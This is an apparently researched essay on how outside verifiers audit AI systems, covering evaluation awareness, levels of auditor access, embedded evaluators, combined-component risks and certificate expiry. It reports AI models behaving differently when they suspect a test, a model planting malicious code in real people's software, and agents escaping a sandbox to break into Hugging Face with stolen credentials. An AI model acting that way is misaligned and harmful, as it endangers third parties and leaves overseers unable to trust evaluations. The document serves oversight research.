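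Other research has looked at whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

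Safety tests can make a model look less safe than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. They studied what AI agents did on long tasks when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct, and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. A verifier may therefore need to know both whether a model suspects it is being tested and what it thinks the test is for.

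Test awareness has already stopped one verifier from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests. But according to Anthropic's report on the model, which Ivanov quotes, the model mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. An evaluator paid for each certificate it issued would have had a financial reason to pass the model anyway.

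AISI had a similar difficulty interpreting its tests of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, in which neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called the result encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests. Models may also be most likely to suspect a test in the scenarios where evidence matters most. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

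Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model suspects a test. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's hacking tests, by trying to get malicious code into software they maintained. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that evaluators should treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

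A failed test can justify withholding a certificate more easily than a passed test can justify granting one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in a recreated situation, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide any meaningful evidence.

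### What verifiers can measure now

Verifiers can measure a narrow product's everyday reliability well, but they can hardly measure how a powerful model behaves outside tests. Most other properties fall in between.

| Property | How well a verifier can test it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a narrow task with agreed answers | Well | The result applies only to similar inputs and to the version tested |
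| Consistency when users reword a question | Well | Consistent answers can be consistently wrong |
| Resistance to attack | Well for known methods, partly for new ones | Attackers keep inventing methods |
| Abilities of a general-purpose model | Partly | Cheating can inflate a score, and a failure may only mean that the tester used the model badly |
| Fairness | Partly | People disagree about the right measure |
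| Failure rates around 1 in 100,000 | Hardly at all before release | The test needs hundreds of thousands of representative trials |
| Good behaviour when the model suspects no test | Hardly at all | The model may recognise the test, and evaluators can try only a few scenarios |

Some of these limits are easier to overcome after release. Hospitals that together processed 1,000 letters a day would produce 300,000 in ten months, enough to estimate a very low failure rate if someone checked the summaries. But patients would suffer the consequences of any failures in the meantime, and waiting for failures is not an acceptable way to learn about catastrophic ones. Access to a model's internal workings may help evaluators detect that it is aware of being tested even when its output doesn't mention it.

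Verifiers can also examine how a developer built and tested its system. Kim and colleagues do this by interviewing the people involved and comparing their work with good practice. They tried this on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. They assume that good processes lead to better systems but do not try to prove it, so a high mark for process is weak evidence that a particular disaster will not happen.

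The properties that verifiers measure best are mostly ones buyers already want for themselves, such as accurate summaries, rather than protections for people who neither buy nor sell the system.

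## What developers let verifiers see

With little more than a login and some letters, a verifier can test how well the hospital's tool summarises them. Only the developer has the evidence needed to find out whether the underlying language model could help a criminal who got past its safeguards, or whether thieves could steal the model. The developer usually decides how much of that evidence to share. Verifiers therefore depend most on a developer's cooperation when the people at risk are not party to the sale.

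### What each kind of access can show

A verifier with access to the public product can check what customers experience, such as how often the system makes mistakes or how it responds to a harmful request, but by then customers are already using it. If the verifier gets access before release, the developer can fix faults first, though the released version may differ from the one tested. In both cases the verifier usually has "black-box" access, meaning it can send the model requests and read the answers but cannot see how the model produces them.

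Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Suppose a verifier asks a chatbot for help with 200 cyberattacks and the chatbot refuses every time. This supports the claim that its safeguards work against requests like those, but the model may still be capable of helping with every attack. To test that, the verifier needs a version without the safeguards. The result shows how much harm the model could do if someone got round the safeguards, or stole the model and removed them.

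Reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, can help show whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. A trace with no sign of that suspicion doesn't prove much, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. A verifier with access to them ("white-box" access) can examine the model's internal activity, or train the model further to bring out abilities that it does not show when asked. These methods give stronger evidence than questioning alone that a model is not hiding an ability, although researchers can still interpret only part of what happens inside a model. "Grey-box" access gives the verifier only some of the internal data.

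Training records show how the developer made the model. They can reveal that benchmark questions were in the training data, or that training rewarded the model for deceiving people. Records of computing power used can also point to a large training run that the developer never mentioned.

Internal documents and staff interviews provide evidence about the company itself. If a developer claims that it releases no model without its safety team's approval, documents can show that the team approved the latest release. Staff can tell verifiers whether the team had time to object, or approved it after managers had already announced the release date.

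A single investigation may need nearly all of these. In November 2026 Apollo Research agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims they will examine. One is that training did not encourage such behaviour, which Apollo can check only with training records. Another is that tough tests do not provoke it, which Apollo needs the models to check. A third is that models have not tried it during OpenAI's own use, which requires records of that use. The last is that a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt, which requires reasoning traces and the systems that monitor them.

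Access to a finished model comes too late for some risks. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model its staff use.

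### Four levels of assurance

At each higher step of the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over a few weeks to a few months, through black-box access and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
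| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices, over months, with grey-box access, decision records and interviews | That the parts they sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in parts they did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, over several years, with white-box access | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
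| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, including hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Very little | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ most when a developer lies. Suppose a company has secretly trained a dangerous model that it uses only internally. Auditors at AAL-1 would test the public model and might truthfully report that they found no evidence it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Auditors at AAL-2 could repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure, and still never learn of the secret model. At AAL-3 they would track the company's computing power and should notice a large unexplained training run, and at AAL-4 they should notice even a fairly small one.

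The lower levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. AAL-1 can expose glaring gaps, such as a safeguard that fails basic tests. AAL-2 can also reveal that a company was negligent or published only its most flattering results. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks the company would cheat whenever it could.

A company can have a high assurance level and still be unsafe, because the level measures how thoroughly auditors looked. At AAL-3, they could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor. A developer that advertised only its level would not be telling customers what the auditors found.

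Auditors can also assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. Developers run many models at once, including internal versions with fewer restrictions, and auditors may see only the best-behaved one. A company might also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditors had approved. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the higher levels to cover the whole organisation.

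Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest developers, but a small one might not be able to afford them. The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be practical by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

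### Practice at the end of 2025

In December 2025, practice mostly fell short of even the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Only a few got early or privileged access. Some government institutes had seen reasoning traces and internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access were rare.

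Most assessments covered a model's abilities and, increasingly, its tendencies, such as whether it deceives people. Few covered how the company managed risk or whether its safeguards worked. Evaluators usually examined a system once, and developers often updated it without asking them to examine it again. Companies took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and their public reports sometimes did not name the evaluators.

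Brundage and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic's assessments of each other's systems as one of the exceptions. They also count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not entirely negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for assessments that its safety policy might later require. It had two of its own researchers review the report and asked METR for an independent review.

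For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it meant to remove before publication, so METR could see what the public would not. METR also asked Anthropic for assurances about the models, followed up in writing and interviewed staff. This was more access than METR had received for any earlier evaluation.

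Some of the secret material mattered to the conclusion. Anthropic argued partly that the models were a continuation of earlier ones, and it told METR how much the effective computing power behind them had grown. Outsiders could not have checked that argument without the figure. METR's questions also helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about how training might affect whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

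METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk, and it could publish its review and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. But METR was critiquing Anthropic's case, using evidence that Anthropic had largely chosen, rather than building a case of its own. A reader who trusts METR can infer that the redacted passages do not undermine the conclusion, but a reader who suspects Anthropic of hiding a dangerous model learns much less.

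METR's later reviews also let readers see how a report changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version Anthropic published on 11 February, and a second review covers a revision METR received on 3 March. METR published both, with an appendix on how they differ. It thought both versions presented the evidence clearly on the whole but would benefit from more analysis in places.

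In May METR again published two reviews, this time of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR recommended the original review, which assessed the text as METR first received it. If a verifier publishes only a review of the corrected version, readers cannot tell how good the developer's original work was.

### Why developers hold back

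Developers have good reasons to limit access. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and a verifier that also works for a rival might accidentally reveal some of them. Details of safeguards could help attackers. Privacy law restricts who may see some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A written finding can also become evidence in a lawsuit.

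These risks can cost more than the audit. Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion if its training methods leaked, and an audit raises the chance of a leak by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss is $1 million, about the price of an AAL-2 audit. Buyers who want only accurate summaries will not pay the developer to take that risk, even if the audit would do a lot to protect the public.

Verification also delays developers. Staff have to prepare documents and answer questions, and a rival may release its model in the meantime. Developers want time to act on what verifiers find, too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Waiting to publish makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but customers keep using the product without knowing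 about the problem.

Other industries have ways to reduce these risks, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to adopt them. Auditors can read sensitive documents on the company's premises or on company-monitored devices. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could misuse it. A developer can show its most sensitive material to only one or two auditors under a strict confidentiality agreement, or divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. In the example above, precautions that cut the added risk of a leak by 90% would reduce the expected loss to $100,000.

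A secure test environment can protect the verifier too. If the developer cannot watch the tests, it cannot train its next model on the questions. Software that protects both sides' secrets has worked in trials with Anthropic and AISI, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

Standard contracts would reduce negotiation and make it harder for a developer to shop around for the verifier that accepts the narrowest terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions called AEF-1. Among other things, evaluators must be free to choose their own methods and must disclose conflicts of interest.

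No contract can make a company share everything. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Developers would then have the same incentive to disclose as Milgrom's salesman, because withholding information would count against them. This approach works only if auditors say publicly what they asked for and did not get.

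### Government testing before release

Governments can offer developers something in return for access, such as secret intelligence about likely attackers. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These built on Biden-era agreements that officials had renegotiated. According to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release*, the immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company had declined to release it publicly.

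On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for a wider range of companies. A developer may give the government 30 days' access to a powerful new model before releasing it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and officials can raise concerns with the developer in confidence. The order does not require developers to get a licence or permission to release a model. In September the White House had still not released the text of the framework that followed in August.

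Thirty days is long enough for some AAL-1 audits but too short for AAL-2. Those thirty days also come at the end of development, so they would not have prevented an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Confidential results do little to help a careful developer win customers.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that governments could do most of the auditing themselves, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to match the industry's pace.

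### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of what had happened. Their report, published in late August, described the scale of the attack and the agents' misconduct. The two non-profits called the investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

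The investigation depended on OpenAI's own staff. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the case. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR each had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

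The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports her reply that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

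In a joint letter on 8 October, the three said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping its promise to bring in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage staff from helping verifiers, because employees do not know what the three did wrong. Written rules on what staff may share with a verifier would protect the company's secrets and make it safer for employees to answer questions.

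### Evaluators inside the companies

By autumn 2026 some verifiers had much deeper access than a year earlier, though customer demand does not seem to have been the main reason. In September, amid public alarm about the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Both companies have since linked their programmes to the accord they signed at the White House that month.

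Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. METR will instead see more of the evidence and publish its conclusions. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

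OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with places for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far. It can choose its own priorities within that run and will see versions of the model from different stages of training.

Developers can set detailed restrictions on verifiers. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's staff will see reasoning traces, records of earlier tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can ask for redactions and Transluce may not publish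 results about internal-only models. A board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report.

Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches its team and whom the company has not approved in advance. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they make it harder for an employee to report something that managers would rather keep quiet.

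Critics say this is not what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

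By the criteria of Brundage and colleagues, Transluce's pilot is about as long as an AAL-1 audit, although some of its access is deeper. Apollo's four-month assessment, which included training records and interviews, is closer to AAL-2. None of the OpenAI assessments meets AAL-3, which would give auditors the authority to examine anything they chose.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because some of the most serious accidents could happen before a model is released. The board committee could act on a finding about an internal-only model, but insurers, customers and the public would not hear of it from Transluce. Transluce does plan to report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so they will at least know where it could not look.

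## How findings reach deployers and stay valid

A verifier's report can help a careful developer win customers only if the customers see it and it still describes the system they are buying. The argument's fifth premise is that both conditions hold, which is hard to ensure when several companies contribute to one product.

A bank might buy an AI agent to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The vendor, which built the agent on another company's language model, claims that the agent reveals one customer's data to another in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At 5,000 conversations a day, the agent could meet this claim and still leak data about 180 times a year. To support the claim, a verifier would need about 30,000 representative conversations without a leak.

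### Three tests of one claim

The model's developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's test results and safeguards. The card might include results from a test like *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), in which researchers ask a business agent outright for other customers' email addresses, phone numbers or order details. Knowing that a model refuses such requests is useful, but the developer has never seen the vendor's software or the bank's records, so it cannot say how often the finished agent will leak customer data.

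The vendor's certificate covers the finished agent, which the verifier has tested on invented customers. A poor choice of invented customers can hide a serious fault. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) shows this with tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents in tau-bench can look up a customer by name and zip code, and no two customers in the released tasks share both, so the lookup never returns the wrong person. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When that customer came first in the database, agents leaked personal details and changed the wrong account. When the lookup also checked the street address, agents completed almost as many tasks as they had before the second customer was added. The fault was in the lookup tool, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

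Ready-made tests are also too small for this claim. *AgentLeak* (2026) offers 250 finance scenarios, including transaction disputes and credit decisions. An agent that leaked in none of them could still be leaking in 1.2% of conversations, 120 times the vendor's limit.

The bank's own trial uses real records. If one conversation in 500 involves a customer who shares a name and postcode with someone else, and the agent reads out the wrong person's details in half of those conversations, the true leak rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit. A trial of 3,000 typical conversations would then have a 95% chance of including at least one such leak. But if no leak occurs in the trial, the bank can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000.

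| Evidence | What it tells the bank | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system card | Whether the model gives out private data when someone asks for it | The vendor's instructions and tools, and the bank's records |
| Vendor's certificate | How often the finished agent leaked invented customers' data | Any feature of real customers that the invented ones lack |
| Bank's trial | How the agent handles the bank's own records | Failures too rare for a small trial, and anything that changes later |

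The bank cannot add the three results together. In this example, the vendor's verifier ran 30,000 conversations and the bank ran 3,000, but these could be counted as 33,000 only if both had tested the same version on similar customers. They did not, and the bank's smaller trial is more informative.

### Why verified parts do not make a verified whole

Even if every company tests its own part properly, the parts can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a simple case in which two components each have one permitted ability, and the two abilities together produce a forbidden one. In the bank's agent, one component might read account records and another might send emails. Neither could leak private data alone, but together they could email one customer's statement to another.

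The proof shows only that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) estimates how often real parts conflict, using a public collection of add-ons for AI agents. The 651 add-ons that passed individual inspection form 211,575 pairs. An automated scan flagged 22% of the pairs, and human checks suggested that roughly one in five of the flagged problems was real. That leaves about 14,000 risks that inspecting add-ons one at a time could not find. Most pairs were harmless, so inspecting the parts is still worthwhile, but a vendor that installs dozens of add-ons creates hundreds of pairs.

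The software around a model can also change its test scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, both directly and inside three kinds of "scaffold", software that organises a model's work. Two scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task between several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered average scores by 7.3 points. Its effect varied widely between models. On the flattery test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

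Much of this came from how the tests worked. The third scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on, and changing the question format alone could shift scores by 5 to 20 points. The models may therefore have been no less safe than before. Buyers still have a problem, because nobody can work out a finished agent's score from its model's score. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

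The configuration also changes after the sale. The vendor may give the agent a tool for emailing statements. The bank may instruct the agent to be more helpful to customers who have forgotten their passwords. A merger may bring in thousands of customers who share names with existing ones, and fraudsters may learn to pose as a customer's spouse. Any of these could raise the leak rate without a change to the model.

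### What the documents carry

A finding may reach the bank as a single line in a sales brochure, without the test conditions. Those conditions matter because small choices can change the result substantially. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI judge graded models' answers under 12 versions of its instructions. The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version, and most of the variation between versions came from rewording alone.

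The bank also needs to know which conversations the testers counted. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge checks a message for leaks only if the agent has done the corresponding part of the task correctly. This sensibly prevents an agent from looking safe just because it did nothing. But from the leak rate alone, the bank would not know what happened when the agent made a mistake, such as opening the wrong account.

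System cards often omit such details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which used a published biology test but changed its multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. Their checklist for reports includes the number of test questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the uncertainty in the result. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer should show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. The checklist covers only chemical and biological risks, though most of its items would also suit a leak test. It measures how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test would score well if it were fully described.

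More general standards are still incomplete. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* includes a section on analysing and reporting results for language models and agents, and its comment period closed in March 2026. In July a network of government AI institutes issued guidance for third-party evaluators that still relied on that draft. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves out tests of agents, deliberate attacks and the interpretation of results, and the bank's claim involves all three. For its own trial, the bank could use NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to design tests for their own needs.

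A structured safety argument, or safety case, keeps a claim together with the reasons for believing it. The vendor would put the leak claim at the top and divide it into smaller claims. One might be that the database releases a record only after the customer has logged in, and another that a filter blocks any account number that isn't the customer's own. Each smaller claim comes with its evidence and assumptions, so the bank can see that the login claim depends on the bank's own login system, which the vendor never tested. A persuasive argument can still omit a way for data to leak, so someone independent has to look for omissions.

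The most detailed evidence is usually in a confidential audit report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the audited company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted copy. They want every report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. A bank that is a large enough customer could ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, as buyers of cloud services often do with security audits. A small firm buying the same agent would probably have to rely on the summary.

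### What European law makes developers pass on

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documents to companies that build products on those models. The law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's page *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents of the documents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, release date, licence and input formats, and information about its training data. The list does not include the results of safety tests. The requirement also covers only companies that integrate the model into their own systems, so the vendor would receive the documents but the bank might not.

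The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to update a model's documentation when the model changes and to keep old versions for ten years, which would help anyone investigating an old leak. A vendor can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and should normally get it within 14 days. The vendor could ask how the model did in leak tests, although the developer may protect trade secrets. The code's standard form also has a space for evidence that a model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint, but only public authorities are entitled to see that part.

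### A report with a grade

Kim and colleagues offer a template for reporting on a whole AI system. The assessors state the date, whom they interviewed and which records they examined. They give each of about 40 topics, from the system's purpose to its monitoring, one mark for process and one for outcomes. These marks determine a grade from 1 to 4 for each of five stages of the system's life, and the overall grade is the lowest of the five. If the assessors lack the access to judge even one topic, the whole system gets a 1.

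A vendor with excellent marks for everything except updates, which it releases without testing, would get a 2 overall, so it couldn't hide a serious weakness behind a good average. But a vendor with thirty such weaknesses would also get a 2. The bank would therefore need to read the grades for each stage, and it still couldn't learn the leak rate from them.

The two trials of this method tested only part of it. For the document-labelling tool, the researchers interviewed four employees of a company that had already withdrawn it. For the housing tool, which was still in testing, they interviewed seven people. They did not collect evidence on outcomes, such as the system's recorded performance, in either trial, so half of the marks remain largely untested.

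They also showed the method to six experts, most of whom thought professionals could use it. One found it less suited to general-purpose AI. Three suggested changes for companies that build on another company's model, such as adding a role for the people who integrate it, as the vendor does in the bank example. Another obstacle is that companies may not agree to be assessed. One expert could not "fathom" any past employer submitting to such an assessment.

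### When a finding expires

A certificate with a date but no conditions leaves the bank to guess whether it still applies. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment that it covers, and to say which changes would require a new assessment. If one of those changes occurs, the certificate should lapse or carry a warning until someone has reviewed it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on how large a change has to be. For the bank's claim, the rules might look like this:

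| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces or retrains the model | Suspend the finding until a full retest |
| The vendor adds a tool that reads or sends customer data | Suspend the finding until a full retest |
| The vendor rewords the agent's instructions | Run a short retest, then a full one if any leak appears |
| The bank adds many customer records after a merger | Repeat the bank's own trial |
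| Fraudsters discover a new trick | Test that trick; the finding for ordinary customers can stand |

A short retest can catch a large increase in the leak rate but easily misses a small one. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 500, a run of 3,000 conversations would almost certainly reveal a leak. If the rate rose only to 1 in 5,000, twice the claimed limit, the same run would find a leak less than half the time. A full retest after every fortnightly update would take 780,000 conversations a year, and a careful vendor would have to recover the cost from its customers.

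A rule that voids the certificate after every change also gives vendors a reason to delay improvements, such as fixes for security faults. If the rule exempts small changes, they can accumulate without a retest, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) warns that updates that are each safe on their own can interact to make the whole system unsafe. A fixed schedule, such as the quarterly retests for AIUC-1 certificates, limits how long changes can accumulate untested, though a vendor might release six updates between retests.

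Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year and review major releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the system's settings and everyday behaviour.

For the bank, monitoring might mean software that compares each answer with the logged-in customer's records and raises an alert if a detail belongs to someone else. Suppose it catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags one safe conversation in 200. At 5,000 conversations a day and the claimed leak rate, it would raise about 25 false alarms a day and find a real leak every two or three days. Staff could handle that many alerts, but they would learn of each leak only after it happened.

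### How incidents travel back

The vendor, the developer and the verifier can learn from a leak only if they hear about it, and they may not. The customer whose data leaked usually doesn't know. The customer who saw the data may not complain, or may complain to a branch that doesn't trace the problem to the agent. European data-protection law requires the bank to report many leaks to a regulator within 72 hours, but it doesn't require the regulator to tell the vendor's verifier.

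If the bank tells the vendor, the vendor has a reason not to pass the news on, because it could lose the certificate as a result. The bank might also be unable to share the conversation without exposing the customer again. And the developer may hear from so many companies that it gives little attention to a single leak at one bank.

Separate reports can also hide a pattern. Suppose ten banks use the same agent, and each has 10,000 conversations and three leaks in a month. At the claimed limit, each bank should expect one leak and would see three or more by chance about 8% of the time, so each might attribute its leaks to bad luck. A verifier that received all ten reports would see 30 leaks where it expected at most ten, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million.

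Contracts could make this easier. The bank could insist on the right to report leaks directly to the verifier, and the vendor could agree to have the certificate suspended if reports exceed a set rate. Each report would need to include the model version, instructions and tools in use at the time, so that the verifier could recreate the failure. Under the template from Kim and colleagues, a company can get the top mark for managing harm only if it logs incidents and its responses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see such records and want serious incidents to prompt a new review.

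### Proving which model the verifier tested

The developer also runs the model on its own servers, so neither the bank nor the vendor can see whether it is the one the verifier tested. The developer could have swapped in a cheaper model or installed the wrong version by mistake.

A verifier can sign a statement that links a test and its result to a digital fingerprint, or "hash", of the model's files. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the files. Anyone can check who signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. But a customer who only sees the model's answers can't calculate a fingerprint without the files, so they can't use the statement to confirm that they are using the model that was tested.

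Trusted hardware can make the link. Some chips provide a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner cannot look into or interfere with. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software is running there, so that someone elsewhere can check it. This process is called remote attestation. *AI Identity* (2026) gives an overview of these methods.

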